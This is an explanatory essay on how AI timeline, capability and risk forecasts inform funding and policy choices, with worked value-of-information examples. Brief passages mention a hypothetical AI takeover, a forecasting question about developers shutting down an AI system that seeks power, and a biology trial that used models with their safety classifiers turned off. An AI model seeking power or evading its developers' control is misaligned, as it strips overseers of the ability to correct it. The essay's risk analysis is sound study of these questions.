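# How AI forecasts inform funding, policy and strategic decisions

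## What a forecast contributes to a decision

AI forecasting means estimating how artificial intelligence will develop and what effects it will have. Forecasts cover questions such as when AI systems will match people at a given kind of work, how much computing power firms will need, how likely serious harm is, and what effect a proposed law would have. Philanthropic foundations, AI companies and governments use these estimates because they have to commit money or write rules years before they can see the technology.

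A foundation with money for one AI safety research programme could pay experienced researchers to adapt existing methods, with results in two years, or train new researchers and support more basic work, with results in ten. The ten-year programme would produce better methods, but they would be of little use if the systems they address arrived in year six. The foundation therefore needs to know how likely the research is to lose its use before the programme ends. A forecast date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) may not help, since the research could lose its use earlier, for example once AI systems can do it themselves. At a June 2026 conference covered by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said more generally that researchers tend to start from the literature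 and would be more useful if they started from questions that policymakers care about.

### Kinds of forecast

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. Most timelines combine extrapolation with considerable judgment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenarios of rapid AI progress. Its simplest model starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the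 milestone. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date becomes November 2027.

Capability projections are narrower and can be tested sooner. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 about the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

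Demand projections forecast quantities such as AI revenue and the chips and electricity needed to supply what people buy. They matter to investors and energy planners, and they can also help forecast when AI capabilities will arrive. The AI Futures Project observed that the leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, and used that relation as a second way to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive.

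Risk estimates give the probability of some harm within some period. They are often expressed in words rather than numbers, which makes them hard to use. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the "superforecasters" (generalists with unusually accurate records), told the same June conference that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Risk estimates also differ in which event they refer to. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes three events: the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and human extinction.

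Conditional forecasts give the probability of an outcome if another event occurs. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI systems achieved certain results on tests of research ability. When the condition is a policy, the decision-maker usually wants to know its causal effect, which is the difference the policy would make with all else equal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that an ordinary conditional question does not ask about this effect.

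### From probabilities to a choice

Suppose the foundation scores its options on a common scale. The two-year programme is worth 40. The ten-year programme is worth 100 if it finishes before AI makes the work obsolete, and nothing if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that AI makes the work obsolete before year ten, and assume for now that this cannot happen in the first two years. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability, so the ten-year programme has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*). If *p* is 30%, that is 70 and the foundation should choose the ten-year programme, but if *p* is 80%, it is 20 and the two-year programme is better. The two programmes have equal expected value when *p* is 60%. This is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best choice switches.

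That threshold depends on the payoffs, so no forecaster can supply it. If the ten-year programme yielded early results worth 20 even when AI overtook it, the threshold would rise to 75%. Colleagues who agree entirely about AI may still disagree about which programme to fund, because they differ over how good the early results would be.

The example also shows why a median date can mislead. Suppose the programme runs from January 2027 to December 2036, and two forecasters both have a median of 2034. One spreads her probability far into the future and gives 55% by the end of 2036, while the other gives 90%. With a threshold of 60%, they should fund different programmes. Two other forecasters might have medians of 2030 and 2034 but both give 80% by the end of 2036. Although their medians differ by four years, they should make the same grant. Finding out which of them is right would not change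 that choice, so it has no value of information (the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before).

The date in a published forecast is not always the forecasters' median. The AI Futures Project released the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" had already moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year. Other members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. A funder who took 2027 as the team's central estimate would have planned for too early a date.

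Suppose we drop the assumption about the first two years, and there is a 50% chance that AI overtakes the research before the short programme ends, a 25% chance that it does so between years two and ten, and a 25% chance that it does so later. The short programme then has a 50% chance of paying off and an expected value of 20. The long one has a 25% chance of paying off and an expected value of 25, so it is the better choice of the two even though it has a 75% chance of finishing too late. Both programmes fail if AI overtakes the research in the first two years, so that possibility doesn't affect which of them is better. The sensible response to it is probably to look for a third option that delivers within months.

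### How far forecasts differ

The forecasts available to such a foundation in 2026 differ widely. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, pools estimates from anyone who answers its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*; Longterm Wiki preserves a copy from March 2026. The question's criteria, which Manifold reproduces in a question of the same name, require a single software system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. In November, the AI Futures Project revised its own forecast and turned to a later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

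| Source and date | What arrives | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder: the company would rather lose its human engineers than AI for coding | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Brendan Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | All authors: likely in 2027 |
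| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI: beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists (80% likely) | Median expert: 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065 |
| Metaculus copy, March 2026 | First general AI system | None | September 2032 |

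The expert panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. If one treats these medians as a single person's beliefs, the overall probability of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Different definitions explain some of the spread, because an AI could replace programmers years before it beats nearly all professionals in every office job at an acceptable price. But they can't explain all of it. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would have to be at least as capable as the panel's AGI, yet the panel's median expert reaches 20% eleven years later.

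Part of the remaining gap comes from new evidence. The main cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out six months after the panel answered. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times, which even their most aggressive August distribution had given less than a 4% chance. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.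 Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worried that others were overreacting.

Track records help only a little in choosing among these groups. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is some reason to move the panel's dates earlier. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because someone can predict next year's benchmarks correctly but misjudge how much they matter. An earlier review, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, compared five groups and judged none especially reliable.

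If the foundation uses the expert panel's numbers, it should choose the ten-year programme, which is worth at least 80, over the short one, which is worth at most 40. Halstead's August figures don't determine the choice if the Automated Coder is the event that matters. Under those figures, the long programme is worth at most 20 and the short one at least 16, so the better choice depends on how much probability he would put on it happening before the end of 2028. The Metaculus date doesn't determine the choice either, since a median gives too little information about 2036. If the November forecast is right, the foundation should probably fund neither programme as designed.

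### Four ways in

So far the forecast has been an input to a calculation. A forecast is used this way when a different number could have led to a different choice, even if the number doesn't decide everything. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke alongside Tetlock and Karger, wanted prediction to carry her "up to the point of decision" and human judgment to take over there.

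A forecast can also act as a trigger. An organisation can commit in advance to act once it observes or expects a certain thing, though people may still disagree about whether that point has been reached. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must be a plausible cause. Because expected progress counts, a forecast can meet the threshold before any measurement does. In early November, the company stated in its filing for a share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought that Anthropic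 had already crossed it. METR's interval for the growth in benchmark scores includes the required factor of 2, so that figure alone can't settle whether she is right.

Forecasts can put an issue on the agenda even when nobody uses their numbers in a calculation. *AI 2027* is a likely example. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the authors had accepted a trade-off: a vague story is more likely to be true, but working through a specific one is valuable even when that version is unlikely. A minister who asks for a briefing after reading such a story has responded to the forecast, but might have done the same if the scenario had been set in 2031.

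Finally, an organisation may make a decision first and then look for a forecast to justify it. Current forecasts vary so much that a company that wants to build quickly and a ministry that wants to wait can each easily find a reputable group whose dates suit it. Whether a forecast informed a decision or only justified it depends on what the organisation would have done had the forecast been different, which outsiders rarely learn.

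### Evidence that a forecast mattered

The strongest evidence that a forecast contributed to a decision is a document from the time that records the forecast, the options and the reason for choosing among them, because it was written before anyone knew the outcome. A memo can still justify a choice that someone had already made in conversation, so early drafts and rejected options are better evidence than a polished final version.

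The decision-maker's later testimony ranks second as evidence. He may know things that were never written down, but he also knows the outcome. Tetlock told the June conference that people often combine limited predictive ability with "a great deal of confidence" in explanations they construct afterwards. Forecasters' testimony about their own influence deserves even less trust, because it benefits their reputation and funding.

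Citation ranks below both, because a footnote in a strategy paper shows only that someone on the drafting team knew about the forecast. The team could have added it to support a conclusion they had already reached.

Timing is the weakest evidence of influence, because two events can share a cause. Anthropic's filing and METR's report appeared in the same week of November 2026, but Anthropic had its own internal data all along and could have reached its wording without METR. The AI Futures revision came five days after METR's report, which alone would prove equally little, but the revision states that the report was its biggest single source of evidence. That statement is good evidence that the report changed the forecasters' beliefs. Showing that the new forecast then influenced a grant or a law would require a similar record from the funder or the government, and companies and security agencies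 often keep such records confidential.

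## Calculating what a better forecast is worth

A funder can estimate what a forecast is worth before paying for it. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out a method for deciding whether to run an experiment before acting. To apply it to a forecast, the funder needs a list of the options, their payoffs in each possible future, the probabilities the funder currently gives those futures, and the likely accuracy of the forecast.

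Suppose a foundation must choose between two research programmes. Timelines are "short" if AI systems that can take over the research arrive within five years, and "long" if they don't. The foundation gives short timelines a probability of 0.4. Payoffs are measured in millions of dollars' worth of useful research.

| Option | Short timelines (0.4) | Long timelines (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
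| Fast programme | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Slow programme | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |

If the foundation has to choose now, the fast programme is the slightly better choice. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the fast programme is worth 3 + 7*p* and the slow one 8 − 6*p*. The decision threshold is the value of *p* at which these are equal, 5/13 or about 0.385.

### Perfect information

Now imagine that the foundation could learn for certain which timeline it faces. It would take the fast programme if timelines were short and get 10, and the slow one if they were long and get 8. Before it learns the answer, it can expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8. That is 3.0 more than it can expect by choosing now, and this difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of option *a* in future *s*, and E means the expected value, then

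EVPI = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

The two terms differ only in when the foundation chooses. With perfect information, it learns the future and then picks the best option, but otherwise it must choose in advance the option that is best on average.

Raiffa and Schlaifer reach the same number through opportunity loss, the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. The fast programme loses nothing if timelines are short. If they are long, it yields 3 when the foundation could have had 8, a loss of 5. Long timelines have a probability of 0.6, so the expected loss is again 3.0. They recommend starting with this figure because it is easy to compute and no study can be worth more. If a proposed forecasting project costs 4, the foundation can reject it without estimating its accuracy.

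Information is worth most to someone whose probability is close to the threshold. At a probability of 5/13, perfect information would be worth about 3.1. A foundation that was already 90% sure of short timelines would gain only 0.5 from it, since the information would probably confirm what it already believed.

The same reasoning applies to real timelines, which spread probability over many dates. Suppose the slow programme's payoff rises by 1 relative to the fast one's for each extra year before AI takes over the research, and the two break even at six years. Raiffa and Schlaifer showed that when payoffs are linear like this, the choice depends only on the average date. One forecaster thinks seven and nine years are equally likely, and another thinks the same of two and fourteen. Both average eight years, so both should choose the slow programme. Perfect information is worth nothing to the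 first forecaster, because the slow programme is better on both of her dates. The second has a 50% chance of losing 4 by choosing the slow programme, so perfect information is worth 2 to him. Two people can therefore agree on which programme to fund and still reasonably disagree about whether to pay for more forecasting.

### Imperfect information

No forecaster can offer certainty, so suppose instead that the foundation can commission a study that is right 80% of the time, whichever timeline is true. The probability that the study predicts short timelines is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If it does, the foundation should use Bayes' rule to raise its probability of short timelines to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, and choose the fast programme, which then has an expected value of 8.09. If the study predicts long timelines, the probability of short timelines falls to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14,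 and the slow programme is better, with an expected value of 7.14. The overall expected value with the study is therefore 0.44 × 8.09 + 0.56 × 7.14 = 7.56, which is 1.76 more than without it.

Raiffa and Schlaifer call this gain the expected value of sample information (EVSI), since they had statistical samples in mind. With *z* for the result of the study,

EVSI = E over *z* of {max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) given *z*]} − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

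All of the 1.76 comes from one of the two possible results. There is a 56% chance that the study points to long timelines, in which case the foundation switches programmes and gains 3.14. If it points to short timelines, the foundation keeps its original plan and gains nothing. Confirming the original plan does not make the study a waste, because its expected value came from the chance that it would change the plan.

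The study also reduces what any later study can be worth. Perfect information was worth 3.0 at the outset, so after this study, on average, only 1.24 is left to gain.

The foundation might also have a third, robust option that yields 7 under either timeline. Its expected payoff is higher than either programme's, so the foundation should choose it if it must act now. Perfect information would still raise the expected payoff to 8.8, but from 7 rather than 5.8, so it is worth 1.8. With the 80% study, the expected payoff is still 7.56, so the study is worth 0.56.

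| How often the study is right | Value without the robust option | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 1.76 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 2.38 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.80 |

The robust option reduces the value of weak forecasts most. Without it, almost any study that does better than a coin toss is worth something, because the foundation starts close to its threshold. When the robust option is available, the foundation should choose the fast programme only if its probability of short timelines rises above 0.57, and the slow one only if it falls below 0.17. A study that is right less than two-thirds of the time can't move the probability that far in either direction.

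These figures assume that the foundation knows how accurate the study is. For AI timelines this is a large assumption, since few long-range forecasts can be checked yet. Suppose the foundation believes that the study is right 80% of the time when it is really no better than a coin toss. It will follow the result and can expect 5.7. Without the robust option, it loses only 0.1, because the two programmes were nearly equal before the study. With the robust option, it loses 1.3, because that option was worth 7. A funder with a good robust option can therefore gain less from a sound forecast and lose more by trusting a bad one.

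### When a forecast is worth nothing

Whether a forecast could change the choice depends on prior beliefs as well as accuracy. A foundation that gives short timelines a 90% probability would still give them 69% after a study with 80% accuracy pointed the other way. That is well above the 38.5% threshold for choosing the fast programme, so the foundation would choose it whatever the study found. The same study is worth 1.76 to a foundation that starts at 40%.

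A forecast that arrives after a decision is useless for that decision, however accurate it is. If a foundation has to commit its budget in December and the results of a forecasting study arrive in March, the study is worth nothing unless the foundation can still change the grant or faces a similar choice later.

The decision-maker may also be unable to act on the answer. If the foundation's donor has restricted the money to slow programmes, even perfect information is worth nothing to the foundation. It might still be worth a great deal to the donor, who could lift the restriction. A ministry analyst is often in the foundation's position, because she can learn something that would justify a different policy, but someone else decides the policy.

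### The cost of finding out

Research takes money and time, which reduce the net value of the forecast. Raiffa and Schlaifer define the expected net gain as the EVSI minus the expected cost of the research. If the 80% study costs 0.5, its expected net gain is 1.26 when the foundation has only the two programmes, and 0.06 when it also has the robust option.

The subtraction makes sense only if cost and benefit are in the same unit. Money is the obvious unit, but Raiffa and Schlaifer also describe a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. The director could measure the benefit of the right choice in patients cured, and the cost of further testing by how it changes the number of patients cured in the trial. For a foundation, the equivalent cost is the research it could have funded with the money it spent on forecasting.

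One forecast can inform many decision-makers, so a study may be worth commissioning jointly even when no single funder should pay for it alone. With the robust option available, a study that costs 1 is not worth buying for one foundation, which gains only 0.56 from it. Two foundations in the same position could split the cost equally, each paying 0.5 to gain 0.56.

Waiting for a study can reduce the expected payoff by more than the study's price, and the loss is greatest when timelines are short. Suppose that waiting a year for the result cuts the fast programme's payoff under short timelines from 10 to 6 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The expected payoff with the study then falls from 7.56 to 6.28, which is only 0.48 more than the foundation would expect from choosing between the two programmes now. The study would therefore not be worth buying at a price of 0.5. If waiting cut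 the fast programme's payoff under short timelines below 4.5, the foundation should turn down the study even if it were free.

### When the plan can change

Many plans can be changed along the way, which can make a long-range forecast much less valuable. Suppose the foundation will learn for free in a year which timeline it faces, and that switching programmes then would lower the value it gets by 1. If it starts with the slow programme and switches when timelines prove short, it gets 9 under short timelines and 8 under long ones, for an expected value of 8.4. If it starts with the fast programme and switches when timelines prove long, it gets 10 and 7, for an expected value of 8.2. A perfect forecast today would still raise the expected value to 8.8, but that is an improvement of only 0.4, compared with 3.0 when the foundation could not switch. The slow programme also becomes the better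 start, because the foundation is less likely to have to leave it.

*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2018) generalised this idea in a model of someone who adjusts a plan in every period as conditions change. The planner loses more the further the plan is from what current conditions require. The financial cost of adjusting the plan rises with the square of the change, so one change of four units costs four times as much as four changes of one unit. Long-range forecasts should therefore be useful, because early warning lets the planner adjust gradually. But the planner also receives new forecasts for every future date in each period, so the forecast for any given date can be updated as it approaches.

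Millner and Heyen first valued a small improvement in forecasts at each range separately. Improvements to long-range forecasts were often worth more, since the distant future is more uncertain and early warning makes adjustment cheaper. They then gave the planner a fixed total of forecast accuracy to divide among all ranges, which allowed later forecasts to correct earlier ones. Even when the distant future was very uncertain, the planner put most of the accuracy into forecasts one to four periods ahead. Very little went to forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment was very expensive.

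If the result carries over to AI, funders should probably spend less on refining dates in the 2040s and more on measuring what current systems do, as METR did in its study of research at Anthropic. In *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, Millner advised planners to think about what they are likely to know when they make later decisions, and to remember that they can adjust.

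The argument is weaker where people cannot adjust. The AEA summary contrasts the planners in the model with a farmer, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it when the weather turns. Some AI decisions are like the farmer's. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and a government that lets a dangerous system go ahead may get no second attempt. If the foundation can't leave either programme once it has started, the value of a perfect forecast today goes back up to 3.0.

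Two of the model's assumptions also fit AI poorly. It treats equally large errors in either direction as equally bad, but preparing for a dangerous AI system five years late could be far worse than preparing five years early. It also assumes that the planner has no effect on the world being forecast. Millner and Heyen therefore think the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than the world's effort to limit it. For the same reason, it suits a small foundation better than a leading AI company or the US government, whose choices partly determine when advanced AI arrives.

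### Whether enough is already known

Some advocates think that better timelines would no longer help the people working on AI risk. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. In her view, most timeline updates "simply are not decision-relevant if you have a strong intervention", and a pause holds up better than most other policies whether timelines are short or long. She accepted that a good estimate can help people plan their own work and be useful for outreach.

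Elmore's conclusion holds only for an intervention that is the best, or close to it, under every timeline. The foundation's robust option pays the same under either timeline and has the highest expected value. Perfect information is still worth 1.8 to a foundation that has this option, because the fast programme would pay 3 more under short timelines and the slow one would pay 1 more under long timelines. If the robust option paid 9.5 under either timeline, perfect information would be worth only 0.2, and if it paid 10 or more, perfect information would be worth nothing. Robustness alone isn't a reason to choose an option either. Without any forecast, the foundation could choose an option that paid 5 under either timeline, but the fast programme would be a better bet.

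Her argument about individual updates is stronger. With the robust option at 7, news that moves the foundation's estimate from 40% to 45% should not change its decision, and neither should most of the news in a typical month. But several small updates in the same direction can add up to a large one, so the foundation should check from time to time whether its estimate has crossed a threshold.

Whether a pause campaign meets the condition depends on its payoffs, and people disagree about those. Elmore treats it as valuable at any level of AI progress. Someone else might think it needs a decade to build enough public support, or that a pause won too early would make a later and more important one harder to get. A forecast could change that person's decision to fund the campaign, because they think its payoff depends on the timeline. Even a committed campaigner has choices that depend on dates,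 such as how quickly to spend her money and whether to concentrate on the current US administration or on those likely to hold office after January 2029.

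## Finding the questions and experiments that would change minds

A funder who pays for forecasting has to choose which questions to ask. Public forecasting sites offer hundreds about AI, but users mostly pick the ones whose answers interest them, and a policymaker may learn little from those answers about the larger issue. In *Conditional Trees*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find more informative questions. They tested it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

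### From interviews to a ranking

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, most of them worried about it, and three were superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best event and estimated the risk of extinction if it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates, building on the earlier events. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how the risk would change if each event did or didn't happen.

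Interviewees described most events loosely. One imagined a "warning shot" in which AI shut many people out of some important part of public life. Question writers turned this into a question that anyone could check in 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems in any country keep at least 1% of the population from their money for a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The project produced 75 questions this way.

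Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction at about 1% or less, then judged the questions. They first spent about a minute on each, which helped the researchers shorten the list, and later about 20 minutes on each question that remained. For each one, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The researchers used these estimates to rank the questions by how much each forecaster should expect the answer to change their estimate of extinction risk.

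### Scoring a question

An event that would transform someone's view may still be a poor thing to ask about if it almost certainly won't happen. The score therefore averages over both possible answers. It is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a person is sure of the answer and highest at a probability of 50%. For a probability *p*,

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

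If *U* is extinction and *c* is the event in the question, then

score = [H(P(*U*)) − P(*c*) × H(P(*U* given *c*)) − P(not *c*) × H(P(*U* given not *c*))] / H(P(*U*)).

McCaslin and colleagues rate a question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the forecaster can expect the answer to remove. They call this the percentage of maximum value of information, because learning for certain whether extinction would happen would remove all the uncertainty and so score 100%.

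One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the "warning shot" at only 0.5%, but thought the risk would rise to 10% if the warning shot happened. The warning-shot scenario therefore accounts for 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, or half of the total risk, so the risk must fall to about 0.05% if the event doesn't happen. The forecast's entropy starts at 0.0114 bits. It would rise to 0.469 if the event happened and fall to 0.0062 if it didn't, for an average of 0.005 × 0.469 + 0.995 × 0.0062 = 0.0085. The question's score is the percentage reduction from the starting entropy, which is about 25%.

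Most scores were far lower. If an event had a 40% chance of happening and would raise the same forecaster's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 0.15%, the question would score about 1%.

The table gives average scores for some of the questions. Eleven experts, whose average estimate of extinction risk was 17%, also answered some of them.

| Question | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
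| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of their money, elections or other basic services | Interviews | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | Interviews | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, there is still no AGI that passes tests of alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) | Interviews | 0.4% | 14.7% |
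| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.3% | Not asked |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular ones from forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters' scores were on average nine times as high for the interview questions (p = .025). For later questions they were eleven times as high, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

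This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method. The researchers chose most of the 13 because those did well in the quick round, and the others because they were popular. With so few forecasters, one person can also determine a question's rank. The "warning shot" question came top for 2030 because of the superforecaster in the worked example, and the other seven forecasters gave it an average score of only about 0.5%.

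The scores also assume that people know how they would react to events that haven't happened. At first, forecasters often gave inconsistent answers. For example, someone who gives an event a 50% chance, and extinction a 1% chance if that event happens, can't put the total risk of extinction below 0.5%. The researchers had them revise such answers, but consistent answers can still be poor predictions of how someone will react. Within a year of the main survey, two of the superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the questions had resolved.

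Based on the experts' answers, questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, but those that resolve by 2030 scored only 0.6%. If these scores are right, little that happens this decade will settle the argument for the experts, and people who have to choose a policy before 2030 can't count on the two camps agreeing first.

### Changing a belief without changing a decision

A high score means that the answer should change what someone believes. It doesn't show whether they would act differently, because this formula, unlike the earlier ones for the value of information, doesn't include options or payoffs.

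Suppose a funder initially estimates extinction risk at 0.1% and would pay for a safety programme if the estimate rose above 0.12%. The question that scores 1% has a 40% chance of changing that decision, while the question that scores 25% has a 0.5% chance. If the funder's threshold were 20%, neither question could change the decision.

An informative event can still be a bad one to wait for. The superforecasters' top question was about AI killing a million people, and most governments would want to act before that happened. A question about an earlier, less dramatic sign might be more useful to them, even if it scored lower. A high score also doesn't show that preventing the event would reduce the risk, since the researchers did not require the events in a tree to be causes of extinction.

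The method is most useful for producing a list of candidate questions, which a decision-maker can check against the choices they face. It is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

### A laboratory trial that surprised forecasters

Sometimes a funder can pay for an experiment and have an answer within months. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and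 OpenAI with their safety classifiers turned off.

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

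| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, though the groups were too small to show that superforecasters are better at this kind of prediction.

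Active Site also wanted the forecasters to say in advance how each possible result would change their view of the danger. Doing so makes it harder for people to explain away an unwelcome result, and lets a funder see beforehand whether any plausible result would matter. The danger was a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median forecaster put the risk at 1.3% if half the participants completed the core tasks, and at 0.3% if only 5% did.

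Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the real result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

Whether a change of that size matters depends on the decision. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would remove the risk entirely, the safeguard is worth $3 billion at a risk of 0.3% and $2 billion at 0.2%. The revision then changes the decision only if the safeguard costs between those two amounts.

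The forecasters may have been right not to revise their estimates further. So few people in either group finished the tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

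The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A repeat with newer models could be worth more than the original if it found a large effect. The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. But their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was only 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

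By their own estimates, a repeat in 2026 would probably have changed few minds. But the same people had been far off about the first trial, so I would not conclude that a repeat isn't worth funding. A funder less confident about the result than they were should expect to learn more from a repeat.

### How much AI timelines explain about growth

Economic policy offers a test of how useful better AI timelines would be. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It described three scenarios for AI capability at the end of 2030. On average, the economists gave a 39% probability to the "slow" scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant; 47% to the "moderate" one, in which it can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days; and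 14% to the "rapid" one, in which it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

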